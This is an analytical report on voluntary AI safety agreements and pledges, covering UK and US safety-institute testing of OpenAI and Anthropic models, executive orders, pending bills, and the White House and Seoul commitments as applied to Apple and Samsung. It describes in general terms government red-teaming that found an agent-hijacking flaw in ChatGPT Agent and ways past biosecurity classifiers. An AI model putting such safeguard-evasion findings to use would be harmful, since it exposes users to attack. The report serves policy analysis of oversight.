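The only joint publication the company names is an earlier paper on monitoring chains of thought, which also involved OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Neither that paper nor the model testing the two organisations had done together since November 2023 can count as a result of the memorandum. It is unclear whether the partnership has produced a joint paper since, and neither partner gave a date for the first one.

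Even so, this is a better starting point for research than LG's announcement, because two teams have named questions to work on and said they will publish. Outsiders can look for the papers in a year or two.

### Safety work and commercial promotion

Critics object that the British agreements mix safety work with promoting the companies' products. Engadget's article on the OpenAI memorandum, *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government*, argued that a government which comes to depend on a company's tools may favour that company when it makes policy. On this view, officials who want to use ChatGPT will be reluctant to accept that it is dangerous. The problem was worse because the same department, DSIT, was promoting the companies' products and, through UK AISI, testing them.

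Other objections were about secrecy and public data. In Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail" and wanted to know which public data OpenAI could use for training and whether the data would stay in the UK. Martha Dark, of the campaign group Foxglove, said that the data would be enormously valuable to OpenAI and that the government was too easily taken in by big technology companies. Tech Policy Press's *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* added that informal agreements can avoid public competition. A government source had said that a similar agreement with Google Cloud didn't go to tender because no money changed hands.

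DSIT's spokesperson replied that the OpenAI partnership gave the company no access to government datasets, and that any future purchase would go through the usual processes. This is a good but narrow answer on data. OpenAI's memorandum has no data protection clause, but Google DeepMind's, which came five months later, does, perhaps partly because of the criticism.

The reply is less convincing on procurement. A company can benefit long before anyone invites bids, by helping officials imagine what they need and getting them used to its product, and the usual processes begin only after that. The reply also doesn't address the mixing of safety and promotion.

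The government announced the Anthropic memorandum on the day it renamed UK AISI and ended the institute's work on bias, Meyer reported. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned at the time that AI systems can amplify social biases and lead to discrimination. The government was therefore planning to explore Claude for public services just as it stopped its own testers from examining bias, a risk that matters a great deal in those services.

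Australian ministers were frank about the commercial purpose. Ayres and Charlton (2026), in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, presented the memorandum as a sign that Australia was "open for business", provided that investment fitted the country's priorities and values. The Australian Government says such agreements are meant to help it work with industry leaders, build relationships and advance its national AI plan. The ministers' implicit answer to the critics is that a government can get more from a company, including on safety, if it also has something the company wants.

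This argument has some merit. A company that hopes to sell to a government has a reason to stay on good terms with that government's safety institute, and a government that runs its services on a model needs to know how the model fails. But the argument holds only if the institute can report bad news without jeopardizing the deal, and none of the four main texts protects the institute's right to publish what it finds.

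The companies' publicity adds to the confusion. In its announcement of the Australian memorandum, Anthropic said it would share findings on the risks of its models and take part in joint safety evaluations. The signed text mentions only technical exchanges and collaborations. Anthropic may well do everything it announced, perhaps under a separate arrangement, but if it didn't, Australia's institute couldn't rely on the memorandum to object. The announcement also included a planned Sydney office and AU$3 million in partnerships with research institutions, provided as Claude credits.

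Anthropic's announcement was more specific about safety than the memorandum it had signed. If the same is true of LG's announcement, LG's memorandum with the Korea AISI commits it to even less than the announcement suggests.

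## The United States testing agreements and what they changed

The clearest evidence that a voluntary agreement with a safety institute can change a product comes from the United States. In the summer of 2025, government testers working with OpenAI under such an agreement told the company about a serious security problem in one of its products, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

### From safety to national security

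On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and each company would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

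NIST linked the agreements to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order less than five months after the agreements were announced, but they remained in effect. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported. A week earlier he had described the institute as a place to find out whether a model was safe, and added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

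On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic now reflected "updated MOUs". Axios saw the new agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails. CAISI had also just changed directors, with Chris Fall replacing a former Anthropic employee who had reportedly held the job for four days.

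The purpose of the testing narrowed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the institute announced agreements on "AI safety research, testing and evaluation", and in 2026 it announced agreements on "national security testing". The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

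### What the agreements commit anyone to

The 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST calls the three newer documents only "agreements", so it is unclear whether they take the same form. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published any of the five texts.

Outsiders therefore don't know how many days before release CAISI gets a model, or whether a developer must respond to what the testers find. They also don't know whether CAISI may publish its findings without the developer's consent, or what changed in the renegotiation.

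NIST says the drafters left room to respond quickly to advances in AI. This is reasonable, since nobody in 2024 could have listed the tests a 2026 model would need. But it may also mean that the agreements contain few firm duties.

### How the testing works

The developer first gives the testers access, often before release. For example, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers used that access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

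Developers frequently provide models for testing with some or all of the safeguards removed. When a model with safeguards refuses a question about a pathogen, it may lack the information, or the safeguards may be blocking the answer. In the second case, a user who bypasses the safeguards could still get the answer.

The testers then examine the model's abilities in fields such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and the strength of its safeguards. For the safeguard tests, Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could start with the easiest and work up. It also shared the safeguards' design, a list of weaknesses it knew about, and live scores from its classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful requests and answers.

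After an attack succeeds, the testers report it, the developer changes the system, and the testers try again. The retest matters because a repair may stop one attack without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI and UK AISI repeated this cycle from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week. Anthropic was in daily contact with the government teams during critical phases.

Some testing can take place in classified settings. A test of whether a model could help build a weapon may draw on secret knowledge about that weapon, which officials can't show to most of the developer's staff. Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, and they give regular feedback through TRAINS, a task force on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

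By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that the developers had not released. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST doesn't break it down by company, risk or result, and an evaluation could take from a few days to several months. No later total appears to be public.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

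Both companies published accounts of the testing on 12 September 2025. The best-documented change is to ChatGPT Agent. In July, CAISI's team found two new security weaknesses in it, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses harmless, but they kept looking and built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of their report.

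This is strong evidence that the agreement had an effect, because the product, the fault and who found it are all known, and the repair followed almost immediately. OpenAI might have found the fault later by itself or through another outside tester, so the agreement may only have brought the repair forward. But even a few weeks could matter to customers already using the product.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. It also fixed settings that had let harmful material pass without triggering moderation.

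According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Developing a general method for getting past them now took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban anyone who tried.

Anthropic made a deeper change, restructuring its safeguards to deal with a whole class of weakness after one discovery by government testers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers examined several versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models, both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. Restructuring takes much more work than a patch, which suggests that its engineers took the discovery seriously.

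The main facts in these accounts are very probably right, since CAISI and the AI Security Institute both knew what had happened and endorsed the accounts publicly. But the companies wrote them, and a story about a fault that a company quickly repaired is good publicity. The institutes' confirmation also adds less than it seems to. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers to "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work, but sends readers to the companies' posts for the details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same.

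The accounts may well be selective, though. Neither company describes a weakness it decided not to repair or a release it delayed because of a test. Some of the failures would have been much harder for a real attacker to find, because UK AISI could see how OpenAI's safety monitors reasoned and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts. The government teams were also only one group of testers among several. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic also pays members of the public who report faults.

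It is harder to say how much of this resulted from the signed agreements. Anthropic writes that the work began as consultations and grew into a continuing partnership, so trust between the technical teams may have mattered more than the agreements' wording. But the agreements gave both sides a standing arrangement for sharing very sensitive material, and a company would probably not give officials an unprotected model without one.

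### What the government sees and what it publishes

Developers decide what to submit. NIST says they "frequently" remove safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't, and a company worried about a particular model could presumably withhold it. A company can also decline to take part at all. The 2024 agreements didn't cover all frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to volunteer, so they were probably more willing than most to fix what the testers found, with or without an agreement.

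The September 2025 posts describe a few repairs, but CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. In June 2026, after reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it resume. Budd argued in his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026) that open findings help other researchers, and pointed out that CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security faults.

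The centre has still published some work on Chinese models, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Chinese developers whose models anyone can download have no agreement with CAISI to protect their secrets, and American officials have an interest in publicising the models' faults. The public may therefore learn more from CAISI about Chinese models than about the ones most Americans use.

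Evaluators can have deep access and still publish their findings. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. No public document gives CAISI a comparable right to publish. CAISI would need protection from its own government as well as from the companies, since officials reportedly ordered it to stop publishing.

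The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 moved part of the testing further from public view. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

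The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or a starting date.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under this design the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres funded by the government, not developers, should check the assessments. This would take time and money, but these centres already have the secure buildings and specialists.

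Classified testing could also weaken the cycle of finding flaws, repairing them and retesting. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer that learns its model is dangerous, but not how, can withhold the model or restrict it broadly. It would struggle to make a precise repair like the one OpenAI made in a day.

### Whether cooperation has to be voluntary

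Supporters of the voluntary approach can point out that OpenAI revealed its monitors' reasoning and built special test versions of its product from one week to the next, which few laws would have required. A company that expected a fine for each fault would be more likely to send lawyers to the meetings than engineers. Voluntary agreements also move faster than legislation. CAISI could add agent security to its work with OpenAI in 2025 without waiting for a change in the law.

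This is a good argument for informal contact between technical teams but a weaker one against a legal duty, because the government can already compel a company and did so in June 2026.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after Trump signed an order that explicitly did not authorise a licensing requirement. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that the government didn't publish its directive. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI evidently did not protect it from the suspension.

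Government compulsion also led to changes in the product. Anthropic trained new classifiers for Fable 5 to block the behaviour that had raised concern, and CAISI stress-tested them, CyberScoop reported. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic and CAISI could therefore work together quickly even when Anthropic had no choice.

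This repair was much more disruptive than the ChatGPT Agent repair, however. Customers lost access to the model for more than two weeks, and Anthropic expected the new classifiers to flag more harmless requests for routine coding and debugging. An earlier, less public test might have avoided much of this. The episode also affects what "voluntary" means in practice, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's model has a strong reason to accept an invitation to be tested, even if it is free to decline.

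### From invitation to duty

On 3 December 2026, company leaders and the heads of the White House's AI task force set the first deadlines for four main goals of a non-binding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January.

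The accord is easier to check than most of the memoranda in Britain or South Korea, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. However, a company that hires its own auditor may choose a lenient one.

Congress is considering three bills that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

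- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations for the testing and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

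The SAFE AI Act would change the developer's position most. CAISI examines what a developer chooses to show it under the present agreements, but the draft act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house.

| Question | CAISI agreements, as announced | June 2026 executive order | SAFE AI Act, draft |
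|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The developer gives access and CAISI tests | The developer volunteers a model and security agencies assess it | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What do they do? | Test major new models and give feedback | Assess hacking abilities with a classified test | Test models against government safety standards |
| By when? | Before and after release, with no number of days announced | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | Before internal or external use |
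| Who checks? | CAISI, on what the developer provides | Agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered | The government |
| What follows if it is not done? | Nothing announced | No penalty in the order | The commerce secretary can block release |

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Developers will have released several generations of models by then if they keep near their recent pace.

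Commenting on a blueprint for mandatory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. CAISI's record of roughly two evaluations a month might be enough for five companies, but it gives little indication of whether the centre could test each model thoroughly enough to justify blocking it.

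Trade secrets are another point of dispute. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had auditors licensed by CAISI look for critical safety incidents, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The risk is real, but developers already give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, which are about as sensitive as anything they own. The objection is therefore stronger against private auditors, who may work for several competitors, than against a government laboratory.

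### What an appliance maker could use

These bills are about frontier models, so they would probably impose few direct duties on a company that buys a model and puts it in a refrigerator. Such a company also has no frontier model to offer CAISI. But CAISI has tested a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, and found, among other problems, ordinary software faults that became dangerous in combination with an AI that acts for its user. A home hub that controls the heating and the front door could have the same kind of problem. Even if another company trained the model, the hub's maker could give an institute an early unit, the design documents and a version with some protections switched off.

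Repairs to consumer electronics would be slower. OpenAI could change ChatGPT Agent in a day because it runs the service itself, but a television gets a repair only when it installs an update, and some appliances never go online. The institute should therefore test an appliance before sale, even though testing after release worked well for OpenAI. If the fault is in a model the maker bought from a supplier, the maker needs a contract that obliges the supplier to repair it.

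A maker could also help build a test without submitting a product, as Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has done with CAISI. The two signed a research and development agreement in February 2025, which lets the US government and a company do research jointly. The first result, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, came out 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale contributed its skill in writing tests, and the government chose the subject.

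Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The partners kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

LG and the Korea AISI could do something similar for household products. The institute would choose a risk, such as a robot that ignores a frightened child's shout, and LG would supply recordings and engineers. The institute would still need a separate set of questions that LG has not seen to test LG's own robots. Publishing several manufacturers' scores would give each a reason to improve and help families choose a robot.

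A firm would find it harder to interest an institute in testing its products than to settle the legal form of an agreement. CAISI's priorities are weapons and hacking, and only hacking is very relevant to home appliances. A maker in the United States would probably have to offer a product whose failure could affect many homes at once, such as a hub that opens door locks. The Korea AISI has a broader remit, so LG could ask it to test for injuries and misunderstandings as well. Before the first test, either institute would do well to agree with the maker on how long it has to repair a fault, and whether the testers may warn the public if it doesn't.

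## Apple, Samsung and the wider voluntary pledges

Apple and Samsung Electronics have no known memorandum with an AI safety institute, but both have signed public pledges on AI safety. Anyone can read these pledges and compare them with what the two companies have published, which isn't possible with LG's memorandum.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, among them IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledge as a step companies could take immediately while the government worked on regulation. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, as it prepared to release its Apple Intelligence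 features. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) reported that experts doubted the pledge had any means of enforcement.

The companies promised to:

- red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
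- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
- study risks to society, including bias, privacy and harm to children
- apply AI to major social problems and teach people about it

Each company was responsible for its own conduct and was supposed to start following the pledge immediately. Nobody had the job of checking compliance, and the pledge included no penalty for breaking it.

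The original version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could have signed it without promising anything about its own products. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This matters for Apple, whose models are well behind the leaders. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) ran standard benchmarks on the model in Apple's data centres and found a large gap to the top models.

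### How researchers scored the signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the promises of all 16 companies with what those companies had published. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point and based on the pledge's wording. For example, they split the commitment on risks to society into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

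The researchers accepted only material that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the pledge's vague wording, so the companies that signed it may well have interpreted it differently too.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of 30. The next-lowest companies scored 37%.

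The signatories did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no audio or image models and got these points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, only because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the results table. Low scores here are partly excusable, because a company that describes its security in detail may help a thief. The eight companies that scored zero on rewards for reporting weaknesses are harder to excuse, since a reward only works if outsiders know about it.

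Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, both for their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. These agreements were the best available evidence that a company had kept its public promise.

### What Apple's score shows

Apple earned its four points for describing its models' capabilities, publishing safety research, working on privacy, and belonging to a consortium organised by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies belonged to the consortium.

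A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that Apple did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so Apple, which is famously secretive, could have fulfilled most of the others without disclosing it. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the other companies had more than fifteen.

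The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study can't show whether signing changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories scored much higher than the next eight, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledge better, which would be a selection effect.

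Some of the indicators suit a frontier developer much better than a phone maker. To get full marks for red-teaming, a company had to test whether its model could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon. Those are odd tests to prioritise for the small model on an iPhone, which summarises messages and rewrites emails. Apple did publish tests of how often its models produced harmful answers, but it got no point for safety evaluations. The researchers refused IBM and Cohere the same point because their tests left out severe risks such as biological weapons, so Apple probably missed it for the same reason.

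But poor fit explains only a little of Apple's result. Eight indicators arguably don't suit the company: the range of risks in red-teaming, the three on model weights, the three on sharing information about risks, and the one on frontier AI for major social problems. Without them, Apple would have four points out of 22, or 18%, and would still come last.

Many of the remaining indicators are very relevant to Apple. It was the only signatory that hadn't published a list of inappropriate uses for its models. It had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Apple sells an image generator to millions of people, and it could do both without revealing any secrets.

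### The two Seoul documents

Companies signed two easily confused texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Samsung Electronics signed both, LG AI Research signed only the weaker one, and LG Electronics signed neither.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May are the stronger text. Their 16 original signatories included Samsung, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

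These commitments are much more specific than the White House ones because they give each company a definite task and a deadline. Anyone can check whether a framework exists and whether it includes thresholds, but there is still no penalty for failing to comply. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), limits the commitments to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models.

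Fourteen companies originally joined the other text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), dated 22 May. It covers AI of any size, but much of it is about innovation, training and support for start-ups. The signatories promised to have "robust internal governance and risk management policies" and to consider, "where appropriate", the results of outside evaluations, such as those by an AI safety institute. The pledge sets no deadline and doesn't require signatories to publish a framework.

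LG AI Research had therefore publicly accepted a role for an institute's test results a year before LG Electronics announced its memorandum. The announcement did not mention testing.

### Samsung's AI Safety Framework

Samsung announced its *AI Safety Framework* around the time of the Paris summit. The five-page document covers on-device AI, which runs on the phone or television rather than on a remote server.

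Under the framework, Samsung's staff check data for quality and privacy problems before they use it, and keep a written record for each dataset and model. Samsung also runs every model through public benchmarks for problems such as toxic language, bias and false statements.

It also has a red team, which first works out the likely threats with the model's developers. The team then attacks the model in an isolated environment, by hand and with automated tools, and reports the results. The developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or switching to a safer one, and the evaluators test again. The process is sensible, and OpenAI went through a similar cycle of attack, repair and retest with UK AISI.

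Neither the framework nor Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles* sets a risk threshold for stopping a release or specifies who can stop one. Samsung's AI Strategy Team manages the process. According to the second document, a council that includes staff from strategy, research and compliance discusses important issues and reports them to a committee chaired by the chief executive.

| Subject | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge | Samsung's framework |
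|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Frontier models and systems | AI in general | On-device AI in consumer electronics |
| Risk thresholds | Required | Not required | None |
| Stopping a release | Required if risks stay above the thresholds | Not required | No rule |
| Who is responsible | Company must assign roles and resources | Company must have internal governance | AI Strategy Team |
| Outside evaluation | Consider results "as appropriate" and explain outsiders' role | Consider results "where appropriate" | None described |
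| Publication | By February 2025 | Not required | February 2025 |

Samsung presents the framework as fulfilling the Business Pledge, and its web page on AI ethics doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The framework fits the Business Pledge well and even goes further, since that pledge didn't require companies to publish anything. But it lacks the most important parts of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung made a day before the pledge.

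Independent trackers have had trouble classifying Samsung's document. In March 2025 METR (2025) listed Samsung and IBM in a footnote as companies that had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, later showed 12 companies with a published policy and six without one, and put Samsung and IBM in neither group. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken their promise to publish, which must include Samsung and IBM. I think the stricter count is closer to the text of the commitments, because Samsung published a document on time but not the one it had promised.

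Samsung's best defence is that the commitments apply only to frontier AI, and that a model small enough to run on a television doesn't qualify. If so, it is unclear why Samsung signed. It could have stated that it had no frontier models and described which capabilities would lead it to adopt thresholds. METR has drafted a sample framework for companies that haven't reached the frontier.

Another signatory, the Korean internet company Naver, went further than Samsung. Its policy includes conditions for halting deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). However, METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere or Nvidia, so Samsung isn't alone in leaving them out.

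### One promise followed through: outside testing before release

Apple and Samsung both promised some form of outside testing, which is also the most obvious thing a safety institute could provide, so it is a useful promise to check against the evidence.

Apple promised a detailed red-teaming programme for major new models, including work by independent experts. In 2024 it reported red-teaming projects with internal and external participants. Wang and colleagues gave Apple no point because these projects didn't amount to a detailed programme. They also gave it no point for internal red-teaming because Apple hadn't described which risks the red-teaming covered.

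Apple's next technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), came out after the cut-off date and is somewhat better. Apple writes that it assessed both its models and its features before release, using "internal and external human evaluation" as well as automatic grading. It lists some of the risks it looks for, such as hate speech and stereotypes, from a scheme with 58 subcategories. People also red-teamed the features to find risks specific to each region, such as a slur that only local speakers would recognise.

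This is reasonable evidence that Apple tests its products before release and that people outside the company take part, but it is weak evidence of independent testing. Apple doesn't identify the external evaluators, who could be anyone from academic experts to contractors paid to grade answers. It also doesn't publish the red-teaming results or describe any release it changed because of them.

Samsung's promise is weaker because of its qualifications. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, it affirmed internal and external red-teaming for frontier models, and said it would explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all". Under the Business Pledge, it has to consider outside results only where appropriate. Its framework describes a red team, but everyone it mentions seems to be Samsung staff.

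Samsung could argue that it has kept to the wording of both pledges. But a customer couldn't learn from either pledge or from the framework whether anyone independent has tested the AI in a Samsung refrigerator. Samsung and Apple could each answer that question about their own products by naming the tester and publishing a one-page summary of the results.

### What became of the pledges

The White House commitments remained in place after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The companies had promised to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and Congress still hasn't passed any. Apple's promise therefore still formally applies, though the administration that obtained it has left office. The current White House has turned to other agreements. Apple isn't among the six companies due to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December 2026.

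Shortly after the Seoul commitments' February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and METR counted 12 frontier safety policies among the 20 signatories.

Lawmakers then turned parts of the promise into legal duties for the largest developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes measurable risk tiers. When the companies signed the pledge in Seoul, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said regulation would have to accompany it. The law and the code target developers of very powerful models, so they probably don't affect Samsung's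 on-device AI.

The voluntary pledges weakened in some respects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or clarity about who makes decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds.

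The institute campaigns for strict action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so it isn't a neutral judge. The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach if they explain why in public. Still, a weaker promise to pause is hard to reconcile with the central commitment, which was to stop if a company couldn't control the risks.

### Public pledge or private agreement

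A public pledge with many signatories may put more pressure on a company than an unpublished agreement with one institute. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. To some extent they have. Researchers could grade 16 companies against the same text and name the ones that had missed the deadline, which nobody could do with LG's unpublished memorandum.

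Companies also seem to care about being compared. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that firms showed little or no interest in its survey at first, but five of the nine it graded in 2026 filled it in. Tegmark has a stake in believing that the index works, and answering a survey is much easier than delaying a product.

The first argument for the bilateral agreement is that its terms can suit the company signing it. Sixteen companies with different businesses can agree only on wording that is vague or that doesn't suit some of them. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for a particular company or a particular role in the supply chain. An agreement between LG and the Korea AISI could specify one robot and one test, and the institute's staff could call LG if the robot didn't arrive, whereas no official has the job of calling Apple about its White House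 commitments.

A bilateral partner can also examine things a company would never publish. CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent and found security faults that no one could have found by grading OpenAI's safety framework.

Publicity also works only if outsiders keep watching, and they mostly watch frontier developers. METR left Samsung's framework out of its detailed comparison of safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frontier developers on 65 criteria. Apple's score of 13% was public and embarrassing, but it came from a single assessment. Unless someone repeats the study, Apple has little reason to worry about being scored again.

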